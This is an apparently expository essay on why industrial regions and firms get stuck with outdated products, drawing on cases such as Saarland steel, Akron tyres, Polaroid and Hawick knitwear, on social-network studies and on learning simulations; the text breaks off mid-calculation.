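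South Saarland responded to the 1974 steel crisis by turning to speciality steel, cutting jobs gradually and, from the mid-1980s, putting money into science and new firms. Teesside's plants belonged to the nationalised British Steel Corporation, which expanded bulk production there until 1977 and then cut it very quickly. Other manufacturers were cutting jobs at the same time, so many steelworkers could not find work that used their skills. In the 1980s and 1990s, policy on Teesside focused on redeveloping land and attracting outside companies.

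Saarland's firms, unions and politicians were closely connected, much like those in the Ruhr, but Evenhuis finds little cognitive lock-in because they argued over important decisions before taking them. The one possible exception is the state's continued support for its steel industry after the federal government stopped paying in 1984. He finds two periods of political lock-in, in the mid-1960s and early 1980s, but attributes them mostly to disagreement and lack of money rather than to protection of old interests. Teesside's organisations had few such connections until about 2000. The fixed beliefs that harmed Teesside were mostly held by central government in London, which made the main decisions, knew less about local conditions and changed its economic doctrine several times.

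Saarland had other advantages. It is close to the centre of the western European market, and its coal mines had been in trouble since the 1960s, so it began to look for new employers earlier. Governments also spent far more on saving its steel industry, and the federal government subsidised its coal for about fifty years. However, Saarland came to depend heavily on making cars, and Ford stopped production at its Saarlouis factory in 2025.

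### Watching the neighbours: Akron's tyres and Swiss watches

Pouder and St. John warn that clustered firms watch each other and miss rivals elsewhere. A former DEC engineer described this habit to Saxenian. On Route 128, he said, people came to see DEC as the centre of the universe, and "Even the non-DEC guys compete only with DEC." DEC's engineers in Palo Alto worried about Intel and Sun, which were also neighbours. Watching them did no harm because they were among the best firms in the world, but the habit becomes dangerous when the best competitor is far away.

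Goodyear, Goodrich and Firestone all grew up in Akron, Ohio, and the state's share of American tyre production reached 67 percent in 1935, according to *Heritage and Agglomeration* (Buenstorf and Klepper, 2005). New ideas spread fast among neighbouring firms. By 1920 every tyre maker in Akron's county and the adjoining ones had adopted the cord tyre, an important improvement, compared with about 60 percent of makers elsewhere.

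Michelin began selling the radial tyre in France in the late 1940s. The National League of Cities' *How Akron Made Space for Entrepreneurs* (2019) describes how this tyre, which lasted about twice as long as conventional tyres, disrupted the American industry from the 1960s. Three of Akron's four big tyre companies later lost their independence within a single 18-month period. Donald Sull's *From the Community of Innovation to the Community of Inertia* (2001) argues that a local community that had once helped firms to innovate later helped to hold them back.

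U.S. Rubber, later called Uniroyal, had its tyre business in Detroit, outside the cluster, so Pouder and St. John would have expected it to suffer less. But it did not survive as an independent company either. Boyd notes in an essay for the University of Houston that only Goodyear, still in Akron, remains of the industry's five giants of the 1930s. Five companies are too few to test the prediction conclusively, but they don't support it.

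A longer-lasting tyre would also have shrunk the industry even if every manager had anticipated it. In the industry's early decades, about two thirds of tyres sold were replacements for worn ones. If that share still held and every tyre lasted twice as long, then even if Michelin took no customers, replacement sales would halve and total sales would fall by a third.

Buenstorf and Klepper also give reason to doubt that closeness made Akron's firms alike. They traced the origins of 126 firms that began making tyres in Ohio by 1930. Akron's firms lasted longer than others, but only those descended from the city's leading tyre companies had this advantage. Firms within thirty miles of Akron did no better than firms far away. A founder who has worked at Goodrich brings its methods, and probably its beliefs, to the new company wherever it is. Akron's firms may therefore have shared a view of the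 business because they had common ancestors, as well as because their managers met each other. The study is about growth, so it doesn't show how firms with different origins would have responded to the radial tyre.

The Swiss watch industry, spread over the towns of the Jura mountains, faced a similar shock but already had the new technology. Engineers in Neuchâtel built a prototype quartz wristwatch in 1967, and the Japanese firm Seiko put the first one on sale in December 1969. Employment in Swiss watchmaking then fell from about 90,000 in 1970 to just over 30,000 in the mid-1980s.

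In *Technological Discontinuities and Flexible Production Networks* (1991), the geographer Amy Glasmeier connects the watch industry's slow response with its organisation. Many small firms specialised in particular parts or in assembly, and cartel rules had long limited competition among them. A quartz watch has no mainspring or escapement, so the firms that made these parts stood to lose their business, and no single company could reorganise the rest. Silicon Valley also had a network of specialists, which Saxenian credits with the region's flexibility. But Sun's suppliers could sell disk drives and chips to many kinds of computer maker, while a maker of escapements could sell only to the watch trade.

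The rising Swiss franc hurt exports in the same years, so organisation was only part of the problem. In 1983 the two largest watch groups merged and the Swatch, a cheap plastic quartz watch, appeared. Swiss firms later earned most of their money from expensive mechanical watches, which makes it harder to call staying with the old craft simply a mistake.

### Conditions that recur and conditions that do not

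| Place | Response to change | Links among local firms or leaders | Who made the main decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruhr | Slow | Close and exclusive | Large coal and steel companies, unions, the state |
| Detroit | Slow | Distant between carmakers and suppliers | Three carmakers |
| Route 128 | Slow | Few between firms | Large minicomputer makers, especially DEC |
| Youngstown | Slow | Dense | One business elite |
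| Teesside | Slow | Few until about 2000 | British Steel and the government in London |
| Akron | Slow | Close | Four large tyre companies |
| Swiss watches | Slow, then recovery | Close | Many small firms under cartel rules |
| Silicon Valley | Quicker | Close but not exclusive | Many firms |
| Allentown | Quicker | Looser, across groups | Two business elites and civic groups |
| South Saarland | Quicker | Close | The state government, after wide debate |
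| Westmünsterland | Quicker | Less binding than in the Ruhr | Many family firms |

Close ties appear in both halves of the table, so they can't be what makes a cluster rigid. Large companies don't explain rigidity either, because HP was as big as DEC and the Swiss watch firms were mostly small. Public money doesn't explain it, because South Saarland received it as well as the Ruhr.

Control was concentrated much more often in the slow cases. In six of the seven, a few organisations or a single elite made the main decisions, and in most of these their income or standing depended on the existing product. The Swiss watch industry is the exception, although its cartel rules had a similar effect. In the quicker cases, people with different interests could start something themselves or at least argue against the plan. This explanation is only a hypothesis, because the researchers who described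 these places already knew how each had turned out, and "a few" is vague enough to be interpreted to fit the pattern.

Established firms knew about the new technology more often than the phrase "cognitive lock-in" might suggest. DEC's laboratory had RISC processors, MIPS had offered one to Apollo, and Swiss engineers had built a quartz watch before anyone sold one. In each case, the people in charge knew about the technology, but their older product was still selling well.

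## Studies of successful firms that could not change

To find out why firms are slow to use a better technology they already have, management scholars have read companies' internal documents and interviewed the people who made the decisions.

### The competency trap

*Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) describes a competency trap, which can occur even when nobody is stubborn. An organisation gets good results from an inferior method, so it keeps practising that method and never gets enough practice with a better one to make it worth using.

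Suppose a workshop earns 10 a day with its familiar method. A better method would earn 6 a day for the first 20 days, while the workers learn it, and 15 a day after that. An owner who tries the better method for a week and compares only current earnings will go back to the familiar one.

| Total earned by the end of | Familiar method | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | 200 | 120 |
| Day 30 | 300 | 270 |
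| Day 36 | 360 | 360 |
| Day 100 | 1,000 | 1,320 |

The practice costs 4 a day for 20 days, or 80 in total. The new method then earns 5 a day more than the old one, so it repays the cost in another 16 days. An owner who needs the most money within 30 days is right not to switch. Waiting also makes switching more expensive, because the old method improves with use. Once the old method earns 12 a day, the same practice costs 120 and takes another 40 days to repay.

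Practice can matter far more than this. Levitt and March cite studies of aircraft factories, which found that the labour cost of the *n*th airframe was roughly

Cₙ = C₁ · n⁻ᵃ

where C₁ is the cost of the first airframe and a is a constant. If a is 0.32, each doubling of the number built cuts the cost by about a fifth. A factory whose first airframe cost 100 would build its thousandth for 11. Now suppose a new method costs 40 percent less at every stage of practice. Its first airframe would still cost 60, more than five times what the factory is used to, and the cost wouldn't fall to 11 until about the two-hundredth.

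Levitt and March think an inferior method is unlikely to last if the alternative is much better. It is also less likely to last if workers can learn the alternative quickly. If they can master it in two days, a week's trial is long enough to show its value. But an organisation that is quick to choose between methods is more likely to stay with the inferior one, because it may drop the new one after a few bad days.

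Success can also mislead people about which of their methods work. When times are so good that almost any method would succeed, an organisation learns to trust whatever it is doing. General Motors in the 1960s, with only two serious rivals, had little way to tell which of its habits produced its profits.

### Core rigidities

Dorothy Leonard-Barton, in *Core Capabilities and Core Rigidities* (1992), described how the things a company does best get in the way of a project that needs something else. She called these obstacles core rigidities. They differ from a competency trap, in which an organisation lacks practice with something new. She studied them in 20 projects to develop new products or processes at five firms. The firms included Ford, Hewlett-Packard and Chaparral Steel, according to AcaWiki's summary of the article.

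Leonard-Barton divided a core capability into four dimensions, each of which can become a rigidity.

- *Skills* are what employees know and can do.
- *Technical systems* are the equipment, software and written procedures that hold what earlier employees learned.
- *Managerial systems* are the arrangements for pay, promotion and training that steer people towards some kinds of work.
- *Values* determine which kinds of knowledge, and which people, the company respects.

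One of the projects was Hewlett-Packard's DeskJet, an inexpensive printer for ordinary users. The company's great strength was its engineers, who had long designed instruments for people much like themselves. Marketing staff tested prototypes with shoppers in malls and returned with a long list of suggested changes, but the engineers accepted only a few. The marketers then took the engineers to the malls. After hearing the same complaints from shoppers, the engineers made most of the remaining changes.

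Hewlett-Packard already had the skills and equipment to make these changes, but its engineers had given little weight to colleagues whose work the company respected less than theirs. A trip to the shops was enough to solve this problem, but values can be much harder to change. General Motors, for example, copied the cords that let workers at NUMMI stop the line without developing the trust that made the cords useful.

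Twenty projects can show how a strength becomes an obstacle, but not how often. Huang and Fukushima (2016), in *Core Rigidities of Knowledge Set in Product Development*, complain that later researchers have treated core rigidities as merely the bad side of a capability and paid little attention to the four dimensions. This is unfortunate because a manager needs to know which dimension is causing the trouble before trying to fix it.

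### Polaroid and the money in film

Polaroid, the leader in instant photography, became good at digital imaging but was slow to sell it. It had a working digital camera prototype by 1992 but did not sell a digital camera until 1996, when many other firms were already in the market. Tripsas and Gavetti (2000), in *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, used the case to study how managers' beliefs affect a company's ability to adapt.

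Polaroid's senior managers believed that ambitious, long-term research led to great products, and that great products created their own market. They also believed that the profit was in film. Polaroid sold its cameras cheaply and made its money on the film customers kept buying, as razor makers do with blades. *Technology & Strategy*, Davies's slides for an MIT course, quotes one interviewee as saying "we make money with the film".

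The managers had good reason, from experience, to hold both beliefs. According to Davies, Polaroid's sales grew by 23 percent a year from the late 1940s to the late 1970s, and its profits by 17 percent. Growth of 23 percent a year multiplies sales about 500 times in thirty years.

When digital imaging arrived, Polaroid's faith in research helped, because managers gave the work money and time. But their belief about film held the company back. They saw little profit in selling a digital camera, which uses no film, and pressed for products that would combine electronics with instant film. Their cognitive lock-in therefore limited what Polaroid was willing to do with the new technology, though it did not stop the company from developing it.

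Polaroid's bankruptcy in 2001 doesn't by itself prove its managers wrong. They had reason to doubt that cameras without film would be very profitable, and phones later took most of that market. Kodak, which also depended on film, went bankrupt in 2012 after a much more determined effort to change. In *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, Vinokurova (2023) examined half a century of the company's decisions, using its organisational charts, executives' speeches, staff newspaper and technical reports, and found little evidence of inertia. Kodak spent heavily on research, sold several digital products and bought firms with promising imaging technologies. From the 1980s it also gave digital technology its own business units.

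Kodak's spending on new technology doesn't rule out lock-in, because a company can spend a lot on a new technology and still hold it back to protect an old one. But the spending does suggest that a film company could lose most of its business even if its managers saw the change coming. So the best evidence of lock-in at Polaroid is the four years between the prototype and the product, rather than the bankruptcy. Some established firms do adapt to disruptive technologies, and Macher and Richman (2004) include Motorola and IBM among them.

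### The Scottish knitwear makers

Polaroid's managers thought alike within one company, but in Hawick, a small town in the Scottish Borders, the managers of competing firms did too. Porac, Thomas and Baden-Fuller (1989), in *Competitive Groups as Cognitive Communities*, studied 17 makers of high-quality knitwear, most of them Scottish, with Hawick as their centre. Over six months they interviewed top managers at about six of the firms (about 35 percent). Their study is still the closest observation of a belief shared across a whole cluster.

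The managers believed they made the best cashmere pullovers and cardigans in the world, for the richest 2 to 5 percent of people in any country. They also thought no one elsewhere could make the same thing. When the researchers asked about competitors, the managers mostly named each other. One owner divided textile firms into smaller and smaller groups until he had only the four or five he considered rivals, all of them Scottish.

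The Scottish firms had about 3 percent of the European knitwear trade. Italian firms sold several times as much as all British firms combined, but the Scottish managers thought the Italian firms were in a different business. One managing director said a Hong Kong manufacturer had copied his company's sweaters "stitch for stitch". He admitted that this was a bit of a threat but said the copies had missed some of the details.

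These beliefs lasted partly because of how the managers learned about the market. They had very little market research, so they relied on sales agents, design consultants, their own visits to shops and trade shows, and talk with neighbours, some of whom ran rival firms within walking distance of their homes. They chose agents whose other goods had a classic look, and those agents sold to shops that stocked classic clothes and whose customers already liked that style.

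Suppose 20 percent of all buyers of expensive sweaters want a classic design, but 90 percent of the customers in these shops do. The agents would honestly report that nearly everyone wanted a classic sweater. The managers would keep making them and choosing the same kind of agent, and the next year's agents would report the same thing.

Social pressure also discouraged change. Managers frowned on competing on price, and some spoke scornfully of larger Scottish firms that had started making sportswear, such as cotton golf sweaters.

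None of this was obviously a mistake in the 1980s. Few of the firms had made a loss between 1972 and 1985, and they were more profitable than other British knitwear makers. Cheaper competitors had pushed them towards the top of the market, where a small firm with skilled workers could do well.

Porac, Thomas and Baden-Fuller (2011) returned to the case after the industry had shrunk badly. Employment in Borders knitwear fell by more than 40 percent between 1981 and 1998 and kept falling, and owners of several famous Hawick firms had sold them, merged them or put them into administration. Porac and colleagues recalled that they had chosen the Hawick firms because they were successful, but had come to suspect during the research that most were heading for trouble. Managers had boasted that they could supply small orders flexibly, but the shops said they had to bargain hard to get their sweaters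 on time. Hindsight may have sharpened this memory, since the 1989 article doesn't mention the shops' complaints.

Cheap knitwear from Asia was the immediate cause of the decline. Italian makers faced the same price pressure and did much better, which suggests the Scottish firms had other options. One local firm, the Hawick Cashmere Company, took up new technology and stayed competitive, so the shared view didn't constrain every firm in the town.

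Porac and colleagues also came to doubt that beliefs alone explained the slow response. A firm that believes in fully fashioned knitwear, which workers knit to shape instead of cutting from cloth, buys machines that make it and hires agents who can sell it. Reversing these decisions is expensive, so the firm has a financial reason to keep promoting the same product.

The evidence for the shared belief itself is good, but it comes from only a few firms, and the researchers had to decide which remarks expressed a common view. Han et al. (2022), in *Competitive Categorization and Networks*, list small scale and poor replicability among the weaknesses of research that groups firms by what their managers think.

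### From firms to regions

Hawick's managers worked for different firms, but many had family ties or had been to the same schools, and they watched each other and got their news through similar channels. A competency trap can spread through a cluster by connections like these. If every workshop in a valley earns 10 a day with the old method, an owner looking for something better sees only other workshops earning 10. Switching alone may also cost a firm more than switching along with the rest of the valley, because the local college teaches the old method and the repair shops stock parts for the old machines.

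A region has no chief executive, though. Polaroid's senior managers could hold back a camera throughout the company, but nobody in Hawick could order a rival to stop making golf sweaters. This leaves people freer to experiment but makes it harder to change everything at once. A town also can't replace the managers of all its firms the way a board can replace a chief executive. Levitt and March note that new leaders tend to judge past results more harshly than their predecessors did.

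A region can also contain several groups with different views. Porac, Thomas and colleagues (1995), in *Rivalry and the Industry Model of Scottish Knitwear Producers*, extended the research to the rest of the Scottish industry and found several such groups, each with its own idea of who its rivals were and how to compete. Not all Scottish knitwear producers shared the beliefs of Hawick's cashmere makers, let alone all employers in the Borders.

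The most important difference is that people can leave a firm without leaving the region. If an engineer at Polaroid, which was based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had quit to start a digital camera business nearby, Polaroid would have had a new competitor, but Greater Boston would have kept the engineer and gained a company. A region can therefore adapt even if none of its established firms does.

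But this works only if the founders can get premises, workers and customers. In the Ruhr, coal and steel companies could refuse to sell land to newcomers. Founders may also bring beliefs from their old employer, as those who left Akron's leading tyre companies probably did.

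## Measured networks: what dense ties carry and what they keep out

Hawick's knitwear managers got much of their news from each other and from agents who sold to the same kind of shop. Sociologists measure patterns like this by asking people whom they deal with and how often, then looking at how each person's contacts relate to what they earn, propose or achieve. Much of this research concerns network closure, the degree to which a person's contacts know each other, and structural holes, the gaps between groups with few or no links.

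### Trust and news

The sociologist James Coleman argued in *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital* (1988) that closure, where a person's contacts also know each other, helps people trust each other. One of his examples was the wholesale diamond trade in New York, where merchants hand each other bags of stones to examine in private, without a contract. The merchants belong to one close community, so a merchant who swapped a good stone for a poor one would soon lose everybody's business. If the other merchants were strangers to each other, he could cheat one and move on to the next.

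In *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973), Mark Granovetter looked at how news spreads. He pointed out that if an engineer is close to both a banker and a teacher, the banker and the teacher will probably meet, so a strong tie is seldom the only link between two groups. Close friends also tend to hear the same things, while an acquaintance in other circles may know of a job or an invention that none of them has heard about.

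In *Structural Holes and Good Ideas*, Burt (2004) emphasises the gap between groups rather than the weakness of the tie. Opinions and habits vary less within a group than between groups, so a "broker", Burt's term for a person with contacts in several groups, sees more ways of doing things. On this account, a close friend in another trade can be as useful as an acquaintance there.

Coleman and Burt can both be right, since a firm needs partners who keep their promises as well as news from elsewhere. But the more time it spends with old customers, the less it has to meet new ones.

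### Burt's measure of constraint

Burt measures the closure around a person with an index called network constraint. Burt (2012), in *Network Structure of Advantage*, describes it as roughly the percentage of a person's networking time and energy that one group consumes. The formula for person *i* is

C = Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ + Σ_q pᵢ_q · p_qⱼ)²

Here pᵢⱼ is the share of *i*'s time and effort that goes directly to contact *j*. The inner sum adds the effort that reaches *j* indirectly, through every other contact *q* who also deals with *j*. Burt multiplies the result by 100.

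Suppose Ana and Bea each have three contacts and divide their time equally among them. Ana's contacts don't know each other, so each one gets 1/3 of her effort directly and nothing indirectly. Her constraint is 3 × (1/3)² = 0.33, or 33 points.

Bea's three contacts all know each other, and each divides his time equally among Bea and the other two. Each contact gets 1/3 of Bea's effort directly, plus 1/3 × 1/3 through each of the other two, for a total of 5/9. Her constraint is 3 × (5/9)² = 0.93, or 93 points.

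If only one of Bea's contacts knew the other two, she would still score 84. So a person whose contacts all deal with one central figure is almost as constrained as someone in a fully closed circle. Larger networks have lower scores.

| Number of contacts | None know each other | All know each other |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33 | 93 |
| 5 | 20 | 65 |
| 10 | 10 | 36 |

The index therefore mixes network size with openness. Someone with ten contacts who all know each other scores about the same as Ana, although the ten may all repeat the same news. Burt's usual calculation also includes only a person's own contacts, not the other people they know. In one of his examples, including those other people lowers a person's score from 71 to 40. This matters for regions because a firm with only local partners may still get outside news through them.

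### Finding a job

Granovetter surveyed professional, technical and managerial workers in Newton, a suburb of Boston, who had recently changed jobs. He asked those who had heard about the job through a contact how often they saw that person at the time. Of 54 people, 17 percent had seen the contact at least twice a week, 56 percent less often but more than once a year, and 28 percent once a year or less.

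This shows that most of these jobs came through weaker ties, but not that a weak tie is more useful than a strong one. Suppose an engineer has 10 close friends and 200 acquaintances. If the friends supply 17 percent of job leads and the acquaintances supply the rest, each friend supplies 1.7 percent and each acquaintance only about 0.4 percent. Later studies of Facebook users found that a strong tie was more likely than a weak one to lead to a job, which researchers call the paradox of weak ties. But close friends often have similar training, so they may end up at the same company without helping each other get there.

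Wang and Uzzi (2022) note that despite many studies, nobody had tested Granovetter's theory causally until researchers used experiments on the professional network LinkedIn. Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues (2022), in *A causal test of the strength of weak ties*, analysed experiments on more than 20 million members. LinkedIn had randomly given members different versions of the algorithm that suggests new connections, and some versions led people to form more weak ties than others. The researchers counted a tie as having led to a job if a member joined a company at least a year after the contact had started there and at least a year after the two had connected.

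A simple comparison of ties again favoured strong ones. But when the researchers used only the differences caused by the random assignment, the chance of a job rose with the number of contacts two people shared, up to about ten, and then fell. Moderately weak ties were therefore the most useful. When they instead measured strength by how often people exchanged messages, the weakest ties were the most useful.

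The experiments are much stronger evidence than the earlier surveys, although members still chose which suggestions to accept. The advantage of weak ties also varied by industry. Adding weak ties led to more applications for jobs in industries that use a lot of software, while adding strong ties led to more applications in less digital industries, which probably resemble coal and steel more closely. A new way of making steel is also much harder to explain than a job vacancy, which an acquaintance can describe in one sentence.

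### Ideas in a supply chain

Burt's 2004 article tests whether brokers have better ideas as well as better job leads. In 2001 he surveyed 673 managers who ran the supply chain of a large American electronics company. He asked each manager what one change would most improve the supply chain, and who they discussed it with. He received 455 ideas, which two senior executives rated from 1 to 5 without knowing whose they were. An idea scored zero if an executive dismissed it without rating it.

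| Manager's network constraint | Average value of idea | Ideas dismissed by both executives |
|---|---|---|
| 11–45 | 2.4 | 14% |
| 46–71 | 1.7 | 37% |
| 72–100 | 1.5 | 43% |

The pattern remained after Burt allowed for rank, age, education and location. Senior managers had better ideas on average, but this advantage disappeared once he took their contacts into account. Still, all the factors he measured together explained only 15 percent of the variation in the value of ideas.

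Burt did not assign managers to networks at random, so a curious manager may make friends in other departments and also have better ideas, without one causing the other. The two executives ran the company's largest business units, so they may have favoured proposals for linking departments, which brokers are well placed to make. Burt doubts that this explains the result but accepts that only an experiment could settle it.

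What happened to the ideas afterwards matters more for lock-in. Managers who discussed their idea mostly did so with people they were already close to. About three quarters of the people they named were among the three most central to the manager's own circle. Burt infers that managers were mainly showing competence and entertaining familiar colleagues, rather than trying to change how the company worked.

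The company paid brokers more and promoted them faster, yet its departments had little contact with each other. Only 15 of the 514 discussion links among its 89 most senior supply-chain people joined different business units. An organisation can therefore reward people with outside contacts and still make little use of what they know.

### Lasting reputations and echoes

Burt's 2012 chapter provides evidence for Coleman's side of the theory, using 46,231 evaluations that analysts and bankers at a large financial firm gave their colleagues over four years. Among new working relationships, 92 percent had lapsed by the next year when the two people shared no contacts, compared with 53 percent when they shared six or more.

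Reputations also lasted longer in closed circles. The correlation between a banker's average rating in one year and the next was 0.73 when the banker's evaluators were closely connected with each other, and 0.09 when they had no contact. Coleman's diamond merchants need lasting reputations, because a cheat would have little to fear if everybody forgot the offence within a year.

But bad reputations were just as stable as good ones. Burt thinks politeness is part of the reason. People tend to tell stories that suit the listener's opinion, so a colleague who already dislikes the banker will mostly hear more reasons to dislike him. People in a closed circle can therefore become more certain without becoming better informed.

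Cognitive lock-in could grow in the same way. In a coal town where everybody expects demand to recover, it is more polite for a manager at dinner to recall the last recovery than to mention a rival fuel. Burt's data are about opinions of colleagues, though, and managers who misjudge the coal market eventually see evidence of their mistake in falling orders.

### New York's dressmakers

*The Sources and Consequences of Embeddedness for the Economic Performance of Organizations* (Uzzi, 1996) examines whether close ties help firms survive, using makers of better-quality dresses in and around New York, where manufacturers sent work out to contractors. Uzzi first spent 117 hours interviewing 43 people at 23 firms. The interviewees distinguished ordinary deals, in which only price mattered, from "special" relationships.

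One manager explained that a factory that knew his style would notice if a rushed pattern was going wrong, while a new factory would just make the garment. Another manufacturer, who planned to move all his production to Asia, warned his close contractors nine months ahead, even though they might have responded by neglecting his orders. He did not tell his other contractors.

Uzzi then used union records on 479 contractors, about a quarter of which failed in 1991. He measured closeness by squaring the share of a contractor's work that went to each manufacturer and adding the squares. A contractor that did 40, 50 and 10 percent of its work for three manufacturers scored 0.4² + 0.5² + 0.1² = 0.42, and one with a single customer scored 1. The predicted risk of failure was 27 percent for contractors that spread their work most widely and 14 percent for those that concentrated it most.

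Writers often cite Uzzi for the finding that close ties help up to a threshold and then do harm. He found that threshold in how a contractor's customers treated all their contractors. He gave each manufacturer a score, which was high if it concentrated its orders on a few contractors, and averaged the scores of each contractor's customers. He did not test for a threshold in a contractor's own ties, and in his model a contractor with only one customer is the safest of all.

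Uzzi estimated that the risk of failure was lowest at an average score of about 0.26, close to the score of a manufacturer that divides its orders equally among four contractors. The odds of failure were about twice as high where manufacturers spread their orders most widely, and three times as high where they concentrated them most. He argues that firms that trade only with each other stop hearing about new methods.

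This result is only suggestive. It is statistically significant by the usual test only if one assumes in advance that the effect runs in the direction Uzzi predicted. His records cover less than two years, and the causation may run the other way, with contractors losing their regular customers because they are already struggling. A single year is also too short to show the main danger of having one customer, since the Ruhr's equipment suppliers would probably have looked just as safe in 1955.

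### Complex knowledge needs strong ties

To learn to handle a difficult fabric, a contractor needs somebody to show the work, watch the first attempts and answer questions, and people seldom do this for someone they barely know. Morten Hansen's *The Search-Transfer Problem* (1999) examined 120 product development projects in another large electronics company. Weak ties between divisions helped teams find useful knowledge elsewhere in the company, but slowed them down when the knowledge they had to learn was complex.

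This weakens the case for weak ties but not for structural holes, because a strong tie can cross a gap between groups. Burt's 2012 chapter cites several studies in which strong ties between groups helped people transfer knowledge or be creative. Such ties are hard to establish, since relationships without shared contacts usually lapse within a year. Among the bankers Burt studied, relationships that lasted three years no longer depended on shared contacts.

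Strong ties may even supply more new information than weak ones. Aral and Van Alstyne (2011), in *The Diversity-Bandwidth Trade-off*, argue that people with more varied contacts tend to communicate less with each of them. If an acquaintance tells an engineer four things a month, three of them new to him, and a close colleague tells him a hundred, five of them new, he learns more from the colleague even though he already knew most of what the colleague told him.

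Aral and Van Alstyne tested their ideas on the contents of emails at a small recruitment firm. According to Burt's summary, brokers there exchanged more varied information, but recruiters in closed networks also performed well if they exchanged varied information. Structural holes thus seem to matter mainly as a sign that someone receives varied information.

### Partners neither too alike nor too different

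The economist Bart Nooteboom uses the term cognitive distance for the difference in how people or firms see and interpret the world. In *Innovation, Learning and Cluster Dynamics* (2005), he argues that a more distant partner has more new things to teach but is harder to understand. If the amount a firm learns is novelty multiplied by understanding, it learns most from a partner at an intermediate distance.

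In the simplest version, novelty rises from 0 to 1 with distance, understanding falls from 1 to 0, and a partner's value is the product of the two. Partners at distances 0.1 and 0.9 each offer 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, while one at 0.5 offers the maximum, 0.25. A steelmaker may therefore learn more from an aluminium maker than from an identical steelworks or a publisher. The best distance is larger for a firm with its own researchers, because they can understand less familiar partners.

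Cognitive distance also shrinks over time when two firms work only with each other. They begin to think alike, so they trust each other more but learn less from each other. Nooteboom infers that a relationship has a best duration as well as a best distance. But two firms that each have their own outside contacts can keep bringing each other new ideas.

The geographer Ron Boschma, in *Proximity and Innovation* (2005), extended this reasoning to other kinds of closeness. Firms can be close in knowledge, organisation, personal ties, the rules and customs they follow, and location. Boschma argued that too much or too little of any of these can hinder learning, and that being in the same place is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. For example, specialists on different continents may understand each other at once, and neighbours may have nothing to teach each other.

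In *Optimal cognitive distance and absorptive capacity* (2007), Nooteboom and several colleagues later tested the idea on technology alliances between firms and found, as expected, that firms innovated most with partners at a middling cognitive distance. But nobody can yet say in advance what distance is best for a particular region, so a writer can explain any failure to learn by saying that the partners were too close or too far apart.

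### What follows for a region

Two hypothetical districts each have 20 firms, and in both, all 190 possible pairs of firms talk regularly, so their internal density is the same. In the first district, no firm has regular dealings with anyone outside. In the second, four firms each work with a customer or laboratory abroad and can pass what they learn directly to every other firm in the district. The first district's dense ties can spread only what its firms already know.

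Dense ties therefore don't make a region rigid on their own, but they may if it lacks outside links. Safford's comparison of Youngstown and Allentown suggests something similar, though there the missing links were between groups inside the city. Burt's 2004 article also cites a comparison of two American biotechnology districts by Llobrera, Meyer and Nammacher (2000), who attribute the growth and adaptation of Philadelphia's district to the many separate networks around its organisations. Like the other paired comparisons, theirs doesn't rule out other explanations.

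An outside link is of little use if, like Hawick's sales agents, it brings back only what the group already knows. Links that only one person holds are also fragile. Burt's supply-chain managers named 592 people outside their own group they discussed their work with, but 95 percent of these contacts were named by only one manager. If that manager left or kept quiet, the others would lose whatever the contact knew.

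Nooteboom suggests that multinational companies can connect a cluster with outside knowledge, and cites research on Italian industrial districts where they have done so. This can work if the company shares what it learns with its neighbours. It also makes the cluster dependent on a company that can move its work elsewhere.

To find out whether a region is cut off, researchers have to ask its firms about their contacts outside the region as well as within it. A survey of local ties alone can measure how dense a group is, but it would give the two hypothetical districts the same score. A count of co-authorship only among AI safety researchers has the same limitation.

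## Simulations and experiments on how connected groups search

In a simulation or a laboratory experiment, researchers can decide who communicates with whom and see whether a closely connected group settles too early on a poor answer. A survey of a district's contacts can't show whether close contact made people think alike or whether like-minded people sought each other out.

### Learning from a shared code

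March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, simulated an organisation of 50 people facing 30 yes-or-no questions about the world. At the start, each person was equally likely to be right, to be wrong or to have no opinion on any question. The organisation also had a code, meaning its rules, training and customary beliefs, which started with no answers.

- *People learn from the code.* Where a person's belief differs from the code's answer, the person adopts that answer with a fixed probability.
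- *The organisation revises the code.* It considers only those members who are right about more questions than the code is, and tends to adopt the answer that most of them give.

Nobody in the model checks an answer against the world, so people can copy errors as easily as truths.

Suppose most of the better-informed members are wrong about one question, and the code adopts their answer. About 17 of the 50 people began with the right one. If people adopt the code's answers with probability 0.9 each period, only about two of the 17 still hold the right answer after one period, and after two there is probably nobody left to correct the mistake. If the probability is 0.1, about six still hold it after ten periods. Some of those six may by then have more right answers than the code, and the organisation can learn from them.

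Fast learners gained at first, because the code was usually more accurate than the average person, but their organisation ended up with fewer right answers. March found that final knowledge was highest when people learned slowly from the code and the organisation revised the code quickly. A mixture of fast and slow learners also did better than a uniform group with the same average learning speed. But the fast learners got most of the benefit from improvements that came mainly from the slow learners, so individuals have little reason to learn slowly.

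March then let the world change, giving each right answer a 2 percent chance of reversing in every period. Once everybody agrees, their beliefs stop changing, so an answer that was right at that point has only a 56 percent chance of being right 50 periods later. The organisation avoided this decay if each member had a 10 percent chance per period of leaving and being replaced by a newcomer with random beliefs. Newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but they sometimes knew something that the code did not. March adds that hiring people who already agree with the code would greatly reduce this benefit.

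### Copying a good solution too soon

People in March's model influence each other only through the code. In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007), David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated people who see their contacts' work directly. Each person copies the best solution among their contacts if it is better than their own, and otherwise tries a small change to their own.

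On a hard problem, small changes can lead to a solution that no further small change will improve, even though a very different solution would be better. Suppose one engineer has a furnace design that scores 60 and can be improved to 70, while another has a design that scores 40 but could be improved to 100. If the second engineer sees the first design now, she copies it and nobody develops hers. If she doesn't see it for a year, her own design may have passed 70 by then, in which case the first engineer will copy it.

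In Lazer and Friedman's simulation, well-connected groups did better at first, because good solutions spread quickly, but worse in the long run. Rapid copying does not cause this harm on an easy problem, where every improvement leads towards the same best solution.

### Four researchers with bad luck

In the furnace example, everyone knows exactly how good each design is. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, considers scientists whose experiments can mislead them. Four medical researchers choose between a well-understood old treatment and a new one that may be better or worse. Each works on the treatment they think is better, and working on the new one is the only way to learn about it.

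The new treatment is in fact better, but the first experiments by researchers C and D both count slightly against it. Each of these results had a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. D began with a belief of 0.66 that it is better, and after seeing both results should believe this with probability

0.66 × 0.4² / (0.66 × 0.4² + 0.34 × 0.6²) = 0.46

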